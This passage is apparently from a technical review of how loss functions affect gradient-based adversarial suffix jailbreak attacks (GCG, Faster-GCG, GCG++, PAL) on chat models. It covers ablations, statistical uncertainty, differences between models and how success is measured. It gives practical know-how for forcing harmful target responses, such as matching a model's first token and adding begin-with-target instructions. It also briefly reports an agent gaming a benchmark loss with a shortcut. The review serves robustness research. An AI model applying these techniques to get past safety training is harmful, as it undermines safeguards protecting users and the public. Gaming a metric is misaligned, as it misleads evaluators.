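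How much one change helps therefore depends on which others are present. The 2024 ablation removed the margin loss from Faster-GCG, so it measures how much the loss contributes to that particular search and can't be used to predict the effect of adding it to plain GCG.

In both versions of the paper, the filter matters most, followed by the distance penalty and then the sampling rule, but the sizes of the effects differ. In the 2024 version, removing greedy sampling lowered the score by 8 points. In the revision, with the other two changes in place, greedy sampling scored 64.2% and uniform sampling 63.9%.

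The revision also shows that a search can become much faster without a change of loss function. Faster-GCG reached a judged score of 66.0% with 64 candidates per step. Plain GCG reached 65.5% with 512 candidates per step and took seven times as long, and its loss was only slightly lower (0.247 against 0.268). Both searches used cross-entropy, so the reduction of about seven-eighths in evaluations came entirely from how Faster-GCG picks its candidates.

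### How much could be chance

Suppose two versions of an attack succeed at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ requests each. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For plain GCG after 500 steps, the rates are 0.56 and 0.34 with 50 requests. The 22-point fall is about 2.3 times its standard error of 9.7 points. For Faster-GCG, the rates are 0.34 and 0.28 with 100 requests, and the 6-point gain is about 0.9 times its standard error of 6.5 points.

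| Search | Requests | Effect of the margin loss | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 50 | −22 points | 2.3 |
| GCG, 1,000 steps | 50 | −6 points | 0.6 |
| GCG++ code without the space, 500 steps | 50 | −14 points | 1.6 |
| GCG++ code with the space, 500 steps | 50 | 0 points | 0 |
| Faster-GCG (2024), 100 steps | 100 | +6 points | 0.9 |

Only the first result is hard to explain by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a fall of about 41, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is not. The interval for Faster-GCG includes zero, running from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 19.

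Even the 22-point fall is less certain than it looks, because it is the most extreme result from four single changes. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in one test, but about 9% of the time in at least one of four independent tests. These four tests aren't fully independent, because they share a GCG baseline.

The calculation also does not account for both losses being tested on the same requests. A paired comparison depends on the number of requests on which only one loss succeeded. If cross-entropy succeeded on all 17 requests that the margin loss did, plus 11 more, the difference is 3.3 standard errors. If the two losses had no successes in common, it is 1.6. For Faster-GCG, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.8 to 2.4 standard errors. Publishing the result for each request would determine the exact values without new runs.

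The two effects, −22 and +6, differ by 28 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. If we use the GCG result after 1,000 steps instead of 500, the difference falls to 12 points, or 1.0 standard error. The longer GCG runs and the Faster-GCG runs are therefore compatible with the margin loss having no effect.

Detecting an effect the size of the one in Faster-GCG would require much larger tests. A test would need about 930 requests for each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 28% and 34% at the usual 5% significance level. Even detecting a difference between 34% and 56% would require about 76 requests for each loss. Comparing the losses request by request would reduce both numbers if the two versions of the attack tend to succeed on the same requests.

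Li and colleagues ran one attack from their revision three times on the same ten requests, and its average loss had a standard deviation of 0.020 across the runs. From this they infer a standard deviation of 0.006 for all 100 requests. These figures measure variation from the randomness of the search, but they don't show how the results would change with a different set of requests.

### Why the tests may point in opposite directions

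If the disagreement is real, the search procedure is a plausible cause. The order of tokens within the shortlist doesn't affect GCG's sampling, but it matters a great deal in greedy sampling. A greedy search that spreads 256 candidates evenly over a 20-token suffix tests only the top 13 or so tokens at each position. A loss that ranks better tokens first could help such a search and do little for GCG. This would explain why the margin loss helped Faster-GCG, but not why it hurt GCG. Neither team reports testing both losses with both sampling rules.

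The measures of success also differ. Sitawarin and colleagues counted exact matches under greedy decoding, while Li and colleagues counted responses that people judged to show the behaviour. This difference does not easily explain the results, because the margin loss is designed to make each target token rank first, which is what an exact match requires. It should therefore have done better in the exact-match test than in the judged one, but it did worse. Scoring the same responses in both ways would show whether the measure matters here.

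Budget is a weaker explanation. The GCG runs made up to 256,000 evaluations in 500 steps, ten times as many as the Faster-GCG runs. In plain GCG, the margin loss trailed by 22 points at 500 steps but by only 6 at 1,000. If that trend holds for shorter runs, the margin loss should have done even worse in the much shorter Faster-GCG test. The trend may not carry over, though, because Faster-GCG makes more progress with each evaluation. Success rates measured throughout the runs, for both losses in both searches, would be more informative than one or two checkpoints.

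The scale of the gradient could also matter in Faster-GCG, because its distance penalty has a fixed weight. If the team kept the weight that suited the margin loss when they switched to cross-entropy, some of the 6-point fall may come from a poorly weighted penalty.

The revision shows that the method can be sensitive to this weight. With cross-entropy throughout, the judged score was 59.2% without the penalty, 60.2% at a weight of 3, 66.0% at 10 and 58.8% at 30. Changing the weight from 10 to 3 or 30 lowered the score about as much as removing the margin loss did in 2024, although differences of this size could again be partly chance.

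It isn't clear that changing the loss would shift the scale that far. While a target token trails a rival, its probability is at most one half, so the cross-entropy gradient on its logit is between 0.5 and 1. The margin loss has a gradient of 1 there, so the two gradients differ by at most a factor of two for that token. Tokens that already lead also contribute to the cross-entropy gradient, and their contributions can reinforce or oppose those of the trailing tokens. Tuning the penalty weight separately for each loss would test this explanation directly.

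The target text may matter too. In GCG++, the margin loss did not lower the success rate once the target matched the way Llama-2 starts its responses. If the targets in the Faster-GCG test were already easier for the model to produce, that could explain why its 6-point gain is closer to the tie in GCG++ than to the 22-point fall in GCG. This explanation is also untested.

### Other recent comparisons

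Confirm Labs also changed only the loss when it tested mellowmax, but it used models trained to resist GCG attacks that use cross-entropy. More recent papers on faster searches often include a new loss but don't measure its effect separately.

Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. They used both cross-entropy and the margin loss but report no direct comparison between them. A more obvious explanation for the speedup than the choice of loss is that Soft-GCG doesn't have to test a large batch of candidates at every step.

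*Claudini* compared GCG with GCG++ under an equal compute budget, using targets of ten random tokens. On Llama-2-7B, GCG reached a lower average loss (4.15) than GCG++ (6.04). GCG++ loses one of its advantages on random targets because they have no formatting conventions to match, but that alone doesn't explain why it did worse than GCG. The margin loss could be the reason, but the benchmark describes its methods as using standard cross-entropy and lists GCG++ as needing no adaptation, so it is unclear which loss this version used.

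The *Claudini* variant that took its gradient from the margin loss and chose candidates by cross-entropy is also hard to interpret. Its loss was slightly worse, but it was trained on a single request, and results on one request may not predict performance on others. In the same setting, TAO-Attack reached a training loss of 0.01 but succeeded on only 30% of new requests, while the best agent-written method had a training loss of 0.13 and succeeded on 80%.

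The benchmark also shows that tuning improves the baseline. *Claudini* used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to tune GCG in 100 trials on a Qwen model. With those settings and the same compute budget, GCG's average loss on Llama-2-7B fell from 4.15 to 3.05. A new loss that beats GCG at its default settings may therefore do worse than a tuned GCG with cross-entropy. The default settings could also put a new loss at a disadvantage, since Zou and colleagues chose them for a search that used cross-entropy. A fair comparison would give each loss the same number of tuning trials and then test both on new requests.

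## Whether gains on one model family carry over to others

The tests that changed only the loss in GCG and Faster-GCG both used Llama-2-7B, so they don't show what the margin loss does on other models. Sitawarin and colleagues also compared cross-entropy and the margin loss on two other chat models. The effect of the margin loss ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 62, depending on the model and whether the target text began with a space.

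A loss function could help on every model even if each suffix worked only on the model it was made for, so gains across models don't show that suffixes transfer between them. A suffix's loss can also move in opposite directions on two models. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked Llama-2-13B with Vicuna-7B as the stand-in model, the loss on Vicuna rose or levelled off while the loss on Llama-2 fell. The two losses fell together only when the team also trained Vicuna on Llama-2's responses.

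### Two losses on three models

The table shows exact-match rates after 500 steps with the GCG++ code. Each rate covers 50 requests, so a difference of two percentage points equals one request.

| Target text | Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Effect of the margin loss | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the space | Llama-2-7B | 78% | 64% | −14 points | 1.6 |
| Without the space | Vicuna-7B | 90% | 96% | +6 points | 1.2 |
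| Without the space | OpenChat-3.5 | 76% | 80% | +4 points | 0.5 |
| With the space | Llama-2-7B | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 |
| With the space | Vicuna-7B | 22% | 84% | +62 points | 7.9 |
| With the space | OpenChat-3.5 | 54% | 36% | −18 points | 1.8 |

The margin loss does better in three of the six comparisons, ties in one and does worse in two, by 14 and 18 points. Those two results don't fit Sitawarin and colleagues' description of it as "generally as good or better" across all settings. Its average lead of about 7 points also depends on the result for Vicuna with the space, without which it trails by about 4.

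Their description fits better if we consider only the target format that suits each model, with the space for Llama-2 and without it for the other two. The margin loss then ties on Llama-2 and succeeds on three more requests on Vicuna and two more on OpenChat. The total gain of five successes in 150 attempts is less than one standard error.

The results show that the effect of a loss can differ between models. With the space, the margin loss gains 62 points on Vicuna and loses 18 on OpenChat. These effects differ by more than six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A tester who tried this target on only one of the two models would probably have chosen between the margin loss and cross-entropy differently depending on which model it was.

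The code changes in GCG++ carried over more consistently. With cross-entropy and no space, they raised the success rate by 22 points on Llama-2, 4 points on Vicuna (from 86% to 90%) and 6 points on OpenChat (from 70% to 76%). The gains on Vicuna and OpenChat amount to only two and three more successful requests, but Vicuna had little room for improvement.

### The token that a model expects first

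Llama-2 tends to start its responses with a space token, and the results suggest that Vicuna and OpenChat don't. Adding the space to the target changed the exact-match rates.

| Loss | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +2 points | −68 points | −22 points |
| Margin loss | +16 points | −12 points | −44 points |

The largest effect of the target format, 68 points, is bigger than any effect of the loss. The format also seems to determine how much the loss matters. The two losses give success rates within 6 points of each other when the format suits the model, but when it doesn't, the margin loss changes the success rate by −14 points on Llama-2, +62 on Vicuna and −18 on OpenChat.

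On Llama-2, the margin loss did the most harm when the target was hard to force. But on Vicuna, it helped most on the target with the space, which was by far the hardest to force, judging by the results with cross-entropy.

One possible reason is that the losses weight the target tokens differently. The targets in these tests average about 18 tokens. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.001 and the other 17 each have 0.8. Under cross-entropy, the first token gets only 23% of the total gradient on the target logits. Under the margin loss with a threshold near zero, it gets all of it, because the other tokens are already the most likely at their positions. This would help if those tokens stayed the most likely while the search worked on the first one, which may have happened on Vicuna but not on Llama-2 or OpenChat. Sitawarin and colleagues don't report the loss at each target position,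 which would show whether this happened.

*Don't Say No* (2024) also attributes many of GCG's failures to the first few tokens of the target, arguing that they can have a high loss even when the average is low. Its evidence is indirect. In a 500-step pilot experiment, the suffixes with the lowest average loss were not the ones that succeeded most often. A high loss on those tokens could explain this, but so could a target text that doesn't lead to the behaviour being tested.

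Before starting a search, a tester can check for a mismatch by asking the model for a pancake recipe, which shows the token it normally uses to begin a helpful answer. The target text can then begin with that token.

### Templates, tokenisers and logits

Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, but the margin loss gave different results on Vicuna and Llama-2. On Llama-2, it did worse without the space and tied when the space was included, while on Vicuna it did better in both cases. The two models split text into tokens in the same way, so the tokeniser and vocabulary size can't explain the difference. The remaining explanations are their chat training and the text placed around each request.

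Part of that text is the system message, which gives the model general instructions before the user's request. Sitawarin and colleagues used each model's default, so their tests changed the instructions along with the model. Llama-2's default is long and tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's only describes a helpful, detailed and polite assistant. Running Llama-2 with Vicuna's message would show how much of the difference comes from the message.

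The rest is the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing robustness, corrects common errors in how other tools build the template, such as wrong end-of-turn markers and misplaced spaces. Together with other tokenisation fixes, these corrections raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the weights, requests and attack unchanged. Errors this large could hide most of the differences between the losses, or be mistaken for them. They can also affect models unequally, because each model has its own template.

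How a tester generates responses can have a similar effect on exact-match rates. To save time, testers often run prompts of different lengths together in a batch. *AdversariaLLM* compared greedy responses from a standard library's batched code with responses to the same prompts run singly. On average, the two versions matched for the first 54.5 tokens on Phi-3-mini, 23.3 on Llama-2-7B and only 7.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. An 18-token target could therefore fail in a batched test on Llama-3.1 even though the suffix works when run alone. A margin loss with a tiny threshold would be especially vulnerable, because it lets target tokens score only slightly higher than the alternatives.

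Models from different families usually have different tokenisers. The same target text may be 10 tokens on one model and 20 on another, which changes how cross-entropy distributes its gradient across the target. If one target token has a probability of 0.01 and all the others have 0.7, the weak token gets 27% of the gradient on the target logits in a 10-token target, but only 15% in a 20-token one. The margin loss with a threshold of zero gives it 100% in both cases, so it may help more on a model that splits the target into more tokens.

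Vocabulary size affects the search with any loss. Cakar and colleagues note that Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, but they could not separate the effects of vocabulary size and safety training. For a 20-token suffix, Gemma 3's vocabulary allows about 5.2 million single-token replacements, eight times as many as Llama 2's. GCG's default settings shortlist 256 tokens per position and test 512 candidates whatever the vocabulary size, so a loss that produces a better shortlist could help more on Gemma 3.

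Models can also differ in how they spread probability over the rival tokens. Suppose the target trails the strongest rival by 1 logit on two models. The first model has no other serious rivals, while the second has 50 more, each with the same logit as the target. The margin loss is 1 on both models, but cross-entropy is 1.31 on the first and 3.98 on the second. The gradient of cross-entropy on the strongest rival's logit is 0.73 on the first model and only 0.05 on the second, where most of the downward push on rivals goes to the 50 that don't outrank the target. The two losses should therefore behave more alike on a model that is confident about its next token.

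The scale of the logits has a related effect. If a model's logits are all $k$ times as large, dividing cross-entropy by $k$ leaves GCG's choices unchanged and gives

$$\frac{1}{k} \log \sum_u e^{k l_u} - l_y \;\longrightarrow\; \max_u l_u - l_y \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

As the logits are scaled up, the gradient of cross-entropy approaches that of the margin loss with a threshold of zero. If the target token leads a single rival by 0.5 logits, the cross-entropy gradient on the target's logit has magnitude 0.38. With logits ten times as large, the magnitude falls to 0.007, which is close to the zero gradient that the margin loss gives.

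Because logit scales differ between models, a margin threshold that works well on one model may be too strict on another. A lead of 5 logits is harder to reach on a model where a typical replacement shifts the logits by a few tenths than on one where it shifts them by several units. Mellowmax on raw logits, as in PandaGuard's code, has the further problem of depending on each model's overall logit level.

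Before a search, testers could run each model a few times to measure the spread of probability and the scale of the logits. Comparing these measurements with the effect of each loss on a dozen or so models would show which differences between the models matter.

### Thirty-three methods on five models

*Claudini* compares a much broader range of models, although it wasn't designed to compare losses. Its random-target test, in which the whole prompt is a 15-token suffix, covers five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The table shows the average cross-entropy on targets held back for the final evaluation. ARCA is an earlier search that also replaces one token at a time, Mask-GCG learns which suffix tokens matter most, and ADC optimises mixtures of tokens that it gradually narrows to single tokens.

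| Search | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| Mask-GCG | 6.40 | 3.79 | 3.56 | 12.34 | 2.00 | 5.62 |
| GCG++ | 10.12 | 6.04 | 7.65 | 7.78 | 2.54 | 6.83 |
| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 8.72 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 7.11 |
| Agent-written method v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

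The rankings change a lot between models. ARCA is third among the published methods on Gemma-7B but 21st on Llama-2-7B. GCG and ADC have almost the same average, yet GCG does better on Qwen and Llama-2 while ADC does better on the other three models. Some of these differences may be due to chance. For example, ARCA's results on Gemma-7B have a standard deviation of 4.5 across targets, which is larger than their mean.

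Model family explains only some of the pattern. ARCA beats GCG on both Gemma models and loses to it on the other three models. Mask-GCG beats GCG on Qwen and Llama-2, but does far worse than GCG on Gemma-7B and comes close to it on Gemma-2-2B.

Llama-2 is unusual in this benchmark. Method v82 ties for the lowest average loss and easily beats GCG on Qwen, Gemma-7B and Llama-3, but it does slightly worse than GCG on Llama-2. AI agents developed v82 using three models, including Llama-2, so the weaker result isn't due to Llama-2 being left out of development. Much of the evidence about margin losses also comes from Llama-2, so that evidence may be a poor guide to other models.

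GCG++ does worse than GCG on all five models, but this isn't evidence against the margin loss, because it is unclear which loss GCG++ used. If it ran with cross-entropy, its results aren't a test of the margin loss. If it kept the margin loss, the benchmark scored it on a loss it wasn't minimising. The same uncertainty applies to Faster-GCG, which also has a much higher average loss than GCG.

The searches were also far from producing their targets. The scores are almost certainly means per target token, since guessing uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary would give a mean of 10.4 and a sum of 104. If so, GCG's average corresponds to a typical target-token probability of 1.2%, and GCG++'s to 0.1%. A lower loss at this stage may not lead to more exact matches by the end of a longer run.

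The benchmark also tests whether settings chosen on one model work on others. Several methods were tuned on Qwen and then run with the new settings on all five models. Each cell in the table below shows the loss with the default settings, then with the tuned ones. I-GCG is the corrected-gradient search from Li, Guo and colleagues.

| Search | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
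|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 → 5.32 | 4.15 → 3.05 | 3.55 → 2.72 | 5.04 → 3.55 | 1.78 → 1.68 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 → 2.24 | 3.69 → 3.16 | 2.44 → 2.01 | 4.89 → 3.27 | 2.05 → 1.86 |
| ADC | 8.62 → 5.24 | 6.63 → 10.89 | 2.57 → 5.74 | 4.25 → 7.02 | 0.27 → 1.27 |

Tuning on Qwen improved GCG and I-GCG on every model, but it made ADC worse on the other four models. ADC takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a step size that suits Qwen may be wrong for a model with larger or smaller gradients. GCG uses only the order of the gradient entries, which may be why its settings carried over better. A margin threshold or a value of $\omega$ for mellowmax could also carry over poorly, because both depend on the size of the scores, so testers who choose them on one model should check them on another.

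### Results on newer models

Recent results show how much success can vary between models even with the same loss. Tan and colleagues ran GCG with cross-entropy on three models from 2024 and 2025, using 200 steps and 100 candidates per step. The table shows the success rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| Requests | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety tests | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
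| Coding tasks | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models also come from different developers. The type of request matters too, since the gap between Qwen and Llama is 23 points on the general tests but only 3 on the coding tasks. Someone who tests a new loss on just one of these models could easily mistake an effect of the model or the requests for an effect of the loss.

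Cakar and colleagues ran Soft-GCG on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. The success rate was 100% on the 270-million-parameter model, 58% at 1 billion, 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The 100% is misleading because the smallest model's responses had become incoherent. Cakar and colleagues don't report results separately for each loss, so the decline doesn't show which loss works better on larger models.

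*Claudini* tested a variant with margin-loss gradients on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier from 2025. The agent tried only one version of this idea, compared with 26 variations in the settings of an earlier idea, so the poor result is weak evidence about what a tuned margin loss could do. Ben-Tov and Sharif better isolated the effect of the loss when they tested clamped cross-entropy on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but they tested only that model.

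Low success rates also make losses hard to compare on newer models. If cross-entropy succeeds on 4% of requests, as on GPT-OSS-20B, a test would need about 550 requests per loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that doubles the rate. If neither loss ever succeeds, the success rate can't distinguish them. Testers could instead count how many target tokens each loss gets the model to rank first, which can reveal progress well before the model produces the whole target.

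## Which measure of success each loss suits

Disagreement over losses comes partly from testers measuring different things. The margin loss suits a test that counts exact matches under greedy decoding. Cross-entropy suits a test of how often the model produces the target under sampling. Mellowmax tracks the least likely target token, which affects both results without determining either. A judge checks whether the response shows the behaviour in any wording, and none of the three losses measures that.

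### A target that barely wins

Suppose a prompt gives each of 20 target tokens a probability of 0.6. Every target token ranks first, so greedy decoding always produces the target. Sampling produces the whole target with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about once in 27,000 responses. A second prompt gives the first 19 target tokens a probability of 0.99 and the last one 0.45, while another token at that position has 0.5.

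| | 20 tokens at 0.6 | 19 at 0.99, one at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Produces the target | Fails |
| Chance of the target when sampling | 0.004% | 37% |
| Mean margin loss, threshold 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Mellowmax of cross-entropy, $\omega = 1$ | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy of the least likely token | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The margin loss picks the right prompt for greedy decoding, and cross-entropy picks the right one for sampling. Mellowmax picks the same prompt as cross-entropy when $\omega$ is 1 and the same prompt as the margin loss when $\omega$ is above about 10.

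The probability of the least likely token, $p_{\min}$, sets limits on the chance of the whole target:

$$p_{\min}^{H} \le p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) \le p_{\min}$$

If the least likely token in a 20-token target has a probability $p_{\min}$ of 0.6, the chance of sampling the whole target is between 0.004% and 60%. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.99, the chance is between 82% and 99%. A mellowmax search that gets every token close to certainty therefore works under sampling too, but one that stops earlier may not.

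A larger margin threshold also helps. If each target token leads a single rival by 5 logits, the chance of sampling the whole target is 87%, though many rivals would lower it. Lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, helps much less. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance for the first prompt rises to only 0.014% if each token has one rival.

### What a loss value can't show

A value of 0.5 means something different for each loss. If the summed cross-entropy is 0.5, sampling produces the target with 61% probability, and greedy decoding will produce it because the loss is below log 2. If the summed margin loss is 0.5 with a threshold of zero, at least one target token scores below another token, so greedy decoding fails to produce the target. A mellowmax value of 0.5 can occur with either result. Plotting two losses on the same axis therefore doesn't show which search is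 closer to its target. A fair comparison computes the same measures on the final suffix from each search.

*Claudini*'s leaderboard scores every method by cross-entropy, which favours methods that minimise it. The first prompt above would score ten times worse than the second, even though the second never produces the target under greedy decoding. *Claudini* warns that a low rank doesn't make a method weak, but its reason is that the benchmark removes parts some methods rely on, not that it scores them by cross-entropy.

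Cross-entropy can predict success well when producing the target is the attack's only goal. In *Claudini*'s test on a safety classifier, the target was the classifier's verdict. Across five methods, the average loss on new requests fell from 1.23 to 1.02, 0.91, 0.37 and 0.23, while the success rate rose from 30% to 40%, 48%, 75% and 80%.

A low loss on the same benchmark can also mislead. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the random target, so it started the search with the target already in the prompt. This cut the average loss on new targets to 0.04, compared with 0.26 for method v82. The researchers then tried to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, output the word "Hacked". Method v82 succeeded every time, while the shortcut did worse than the best tuned existing method, which succeeded 82% of the time.

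A loss can also keep falling while the attack never succeeds. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, describe a defence that fine-tunes a model so that suffixes containing certain rare tokens look promising during a search but don't work. They ran GCG against a defended Qwen-2.5-7B and gave the attacker the full list of those tokens. The average loss fell from 1.190 after 1,000 steps to 1.070 after 2,000 and 0.952 after 4,000, but the judged success rate stayed at zero.

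The loss was still high, which makes that result less surprising. If the loss of 0.952 is a mean per token, as is common in GCG code, the chance of sampling a 20-token target exactly is less than one in 100 million. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, an average loss of 0.9 came with only 3% exact matches.

Du and colleagues tested GCG on three models, and its loss fell by a larger proportion on the defended version of each model than on the original. Yet GCG succeeded in only 9 of 300 attempts on the defended models, compared with 106 of 300 on the originals. A tester who judged robustness by how far the loss fell would have wrongly concluded that the defence made the models less robust.

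### Exact matches and judged success

When many wordings would count as success, checking for an exact match with the target can miss most of the successful attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL, their attack on models behind a paid interface, on 50 requests, and two of the researchers labelled each response. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, the attack succeeded on 37 requests, but the model repeated the target word for word in only 6 of those. Some responses differed from the target only by a contraction, such as "here's" for "here is". Others began with "Sure thing!" or went straight to the requested content.

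The table shows both measures for two versions of PAL, one of which also fine-tunes the stand-in model on the hidden model's responses.

| Model | Fine-tuned stand-in | Exact matches | Judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No | 38% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | No | 28% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | Yes | 18% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | No | 16% | 70% |
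| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | Yes | 12% | 74% |

The two measures rank the models' robustness differently. Both GPT-3.5 models look harder to attack than Llama-2 by exact matches, but are much easier by judged success. Fine-tuning lowered exact matches and raised judged success on both GPT-3.5 models, but each of these changes was only two to five requests, so they could be due to chance.

An exact match can also overstate success if the model produces the target text but then continues harmlessly, as Gemma 1.1 did in the test by Geisler and colleagues. Comparing losses by exact matches therefore shows which one gets the model to produce the target text more often, but the ranking could change if a judge rated the full responses for harm.

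Many testers use a simpler check that counts a response as a success if it contains no common refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". Tan and colleagues call this a prefix check and compared it with judgements by GPT-4o.

| Requests | Model | Prefix check | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety tests | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| General safety tests | Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
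| Coding tasks | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Coding tasks | Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 63.4% |

The prefix check overstates success by 17 to 31 points, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. It can also make a change to the search look useful when it isn't. T-GCG, the variant with controlled randomness, raised the prefix score on Llama-3.2-1B from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the success rate judged by GPT-4o stayed about the same. A new loss that only made refusal phrases rarer could produce the same false improvement.

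### Judging more than one response

Most tests are based on a single greedy response, although deployed systems usually sample and many people may send similar requests. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 500 in one comparison. They counted an attempt as a success if a judge model scored any response above 0.5 for harm.

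They also tested a loss with no target text. It rewards prompts that make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(x) = \sum_{v \in S} p(v \mid x) \log p(v \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed first tokens, which excludes control tokens such as the end-of-response token, and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over $S$. The loss is close to zero when the model nearly always begins with a refusal, and it falls as other openings become more likely.

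The table shows success rates on 100 requests after 250 steps of GCG. Two of the models have extra protection. One is a Llama 2 trained to refuse even after an affirmative opening, and the other is a Llama 3 with a defence called Circuit Breakers.

| Model | Cross-entropy, 1 response | Entropy, 1 response | Cross-entropy, 50 responses | Entropy, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
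| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra training | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |

With one response, cross-entropy does better than the entropy loss on all four models. With 50, the entropy loss is slightly ahead on two of them, although leads of 3 and 5 points on 100 requests could easily be chance. The number of responses also changes which model looks safer. Under cross-entropy, Gemma 3 1B appears more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one response but less robust with 50.

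Beyer and colleagues also found that, as GCG ran on Llama 3.1 8B, it made refusals rarer but didn't make the remaining responses more harmful. If this holds more widely, making an affirmative opening even more likely helps little once the model has stopped refusing. Stopping the search early and sampling more responses may be more efficient, since one GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses.

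They didn't test a margin or mellowmax loss. A margin search with a tiny threshold should produce few exact matches under sampling, but it might still do well by this measure because only one of the 50 responses has to succeed, in any wording.

### Guiding instead of forcing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that a search shouldn't try to force the whole target, because exact forcing penalises harmless deviations, especially late in the target. Suppose the target is "Here's a recipe for pancakes:" followed by "Step 1". A response that says "fluffy pancakes" or puts "Step 1" in bold is just as useful, but it doesn't match the target. Llama 3 tends to put such headings in bold and Llama 2 doesn't, so forcing the late tokens can also tie a prompt to one model's habits.

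The losses that suit exact matches may waste the most effort when a judge decides success. Suppose 19 of 20 target tokens have a probability of 0.9, and the last is a formatting token at 0.01 because the model prefers bold. That token gets 34% of the total gradient on the target logits under cross-entropy, 98% under mellowmax with $\omega = 1$, and 100% under the margin loss with a threshold of zero. This is the right priority for an exact match, but the formatting wouldn't change a judge's verdict.

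Yang and colleagues added an instruction asking the model to begin with the target text, and they changed the loss to cover only the first few target tokens. They searched for prompts on 20 requests and tested them on 200, with three runs for each version. The table shows average judged success on the model used for the search, with the average over seven other models in brackets.

| Version | Search on Llama 3 8B | Search on Llama 2 7B |
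|---|---|---|
| Adapted GCG, full target | 31.5% (18.4%) | 50.8% (20.5%) |
| First tokens only | 25.8% (14.1%) | 20.7% (18.6%) |
| Instruction, full target | 51.0% (44.8%) | 81.7% (49.3%) |
| Instruction, first tokens only | 85.2% (50.3%) | 77.8% (49.9%) |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. Dropping the late tokens without the instruction lowered success on both models, while dropping them with it raised success substantially on Llama 3 but not on Llama 2, which may already tend to answer in the target's format. The Llama 3 result with the full target is uncertain because its standard deviation across the three runs was 25 points.

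A separate test on Llama 3 varied how many target tokens the loss covered. Scoring the full target instead of two tokens lowered success on Llama 3 from 85.2% to 71.8%. When the same prompts were tried on Llama 2, scoring the full target lowered success from 21% to 2.5%. Scoring the later tokens therefore seems to reduce success most when a prompt has to work on a different, well-defended model.

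Defenders of the fixed target can reply that it keeps the optimisation problem well defined. Two testers with the same model, prompt and target should compute nearly the same loss, while two judges may disagree about the same response. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give reasons to distrust judges, though they don't defend exact forcing in particular. People disagree about what counts as harmful, some studies found model judges only slightly more accurate than guessing, and a company can change a proprietary judge between tests. They recommend measurable sub-problems and shared leaderboards.

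*Claudini*'s random targets fit that advice. They have no meaning, so no other wording could count as a success and the test needs no judge. They are good for comparing how well each loss forces text, but the objection that forcing text is a poor measure of robustness still applies.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because the guiding loss still uses a fixed target. Yang and colleagues shorten the text that the search must make the model produce and have a judge assess the rest of the response. A tester could compare cross-entropy, margin and mellowmax losses on the same short target, with one judge scoring all the responses. The losses would probably differ less than on a full target, since a two-token target leaves few ways to make one token more likely at the expense of the other.
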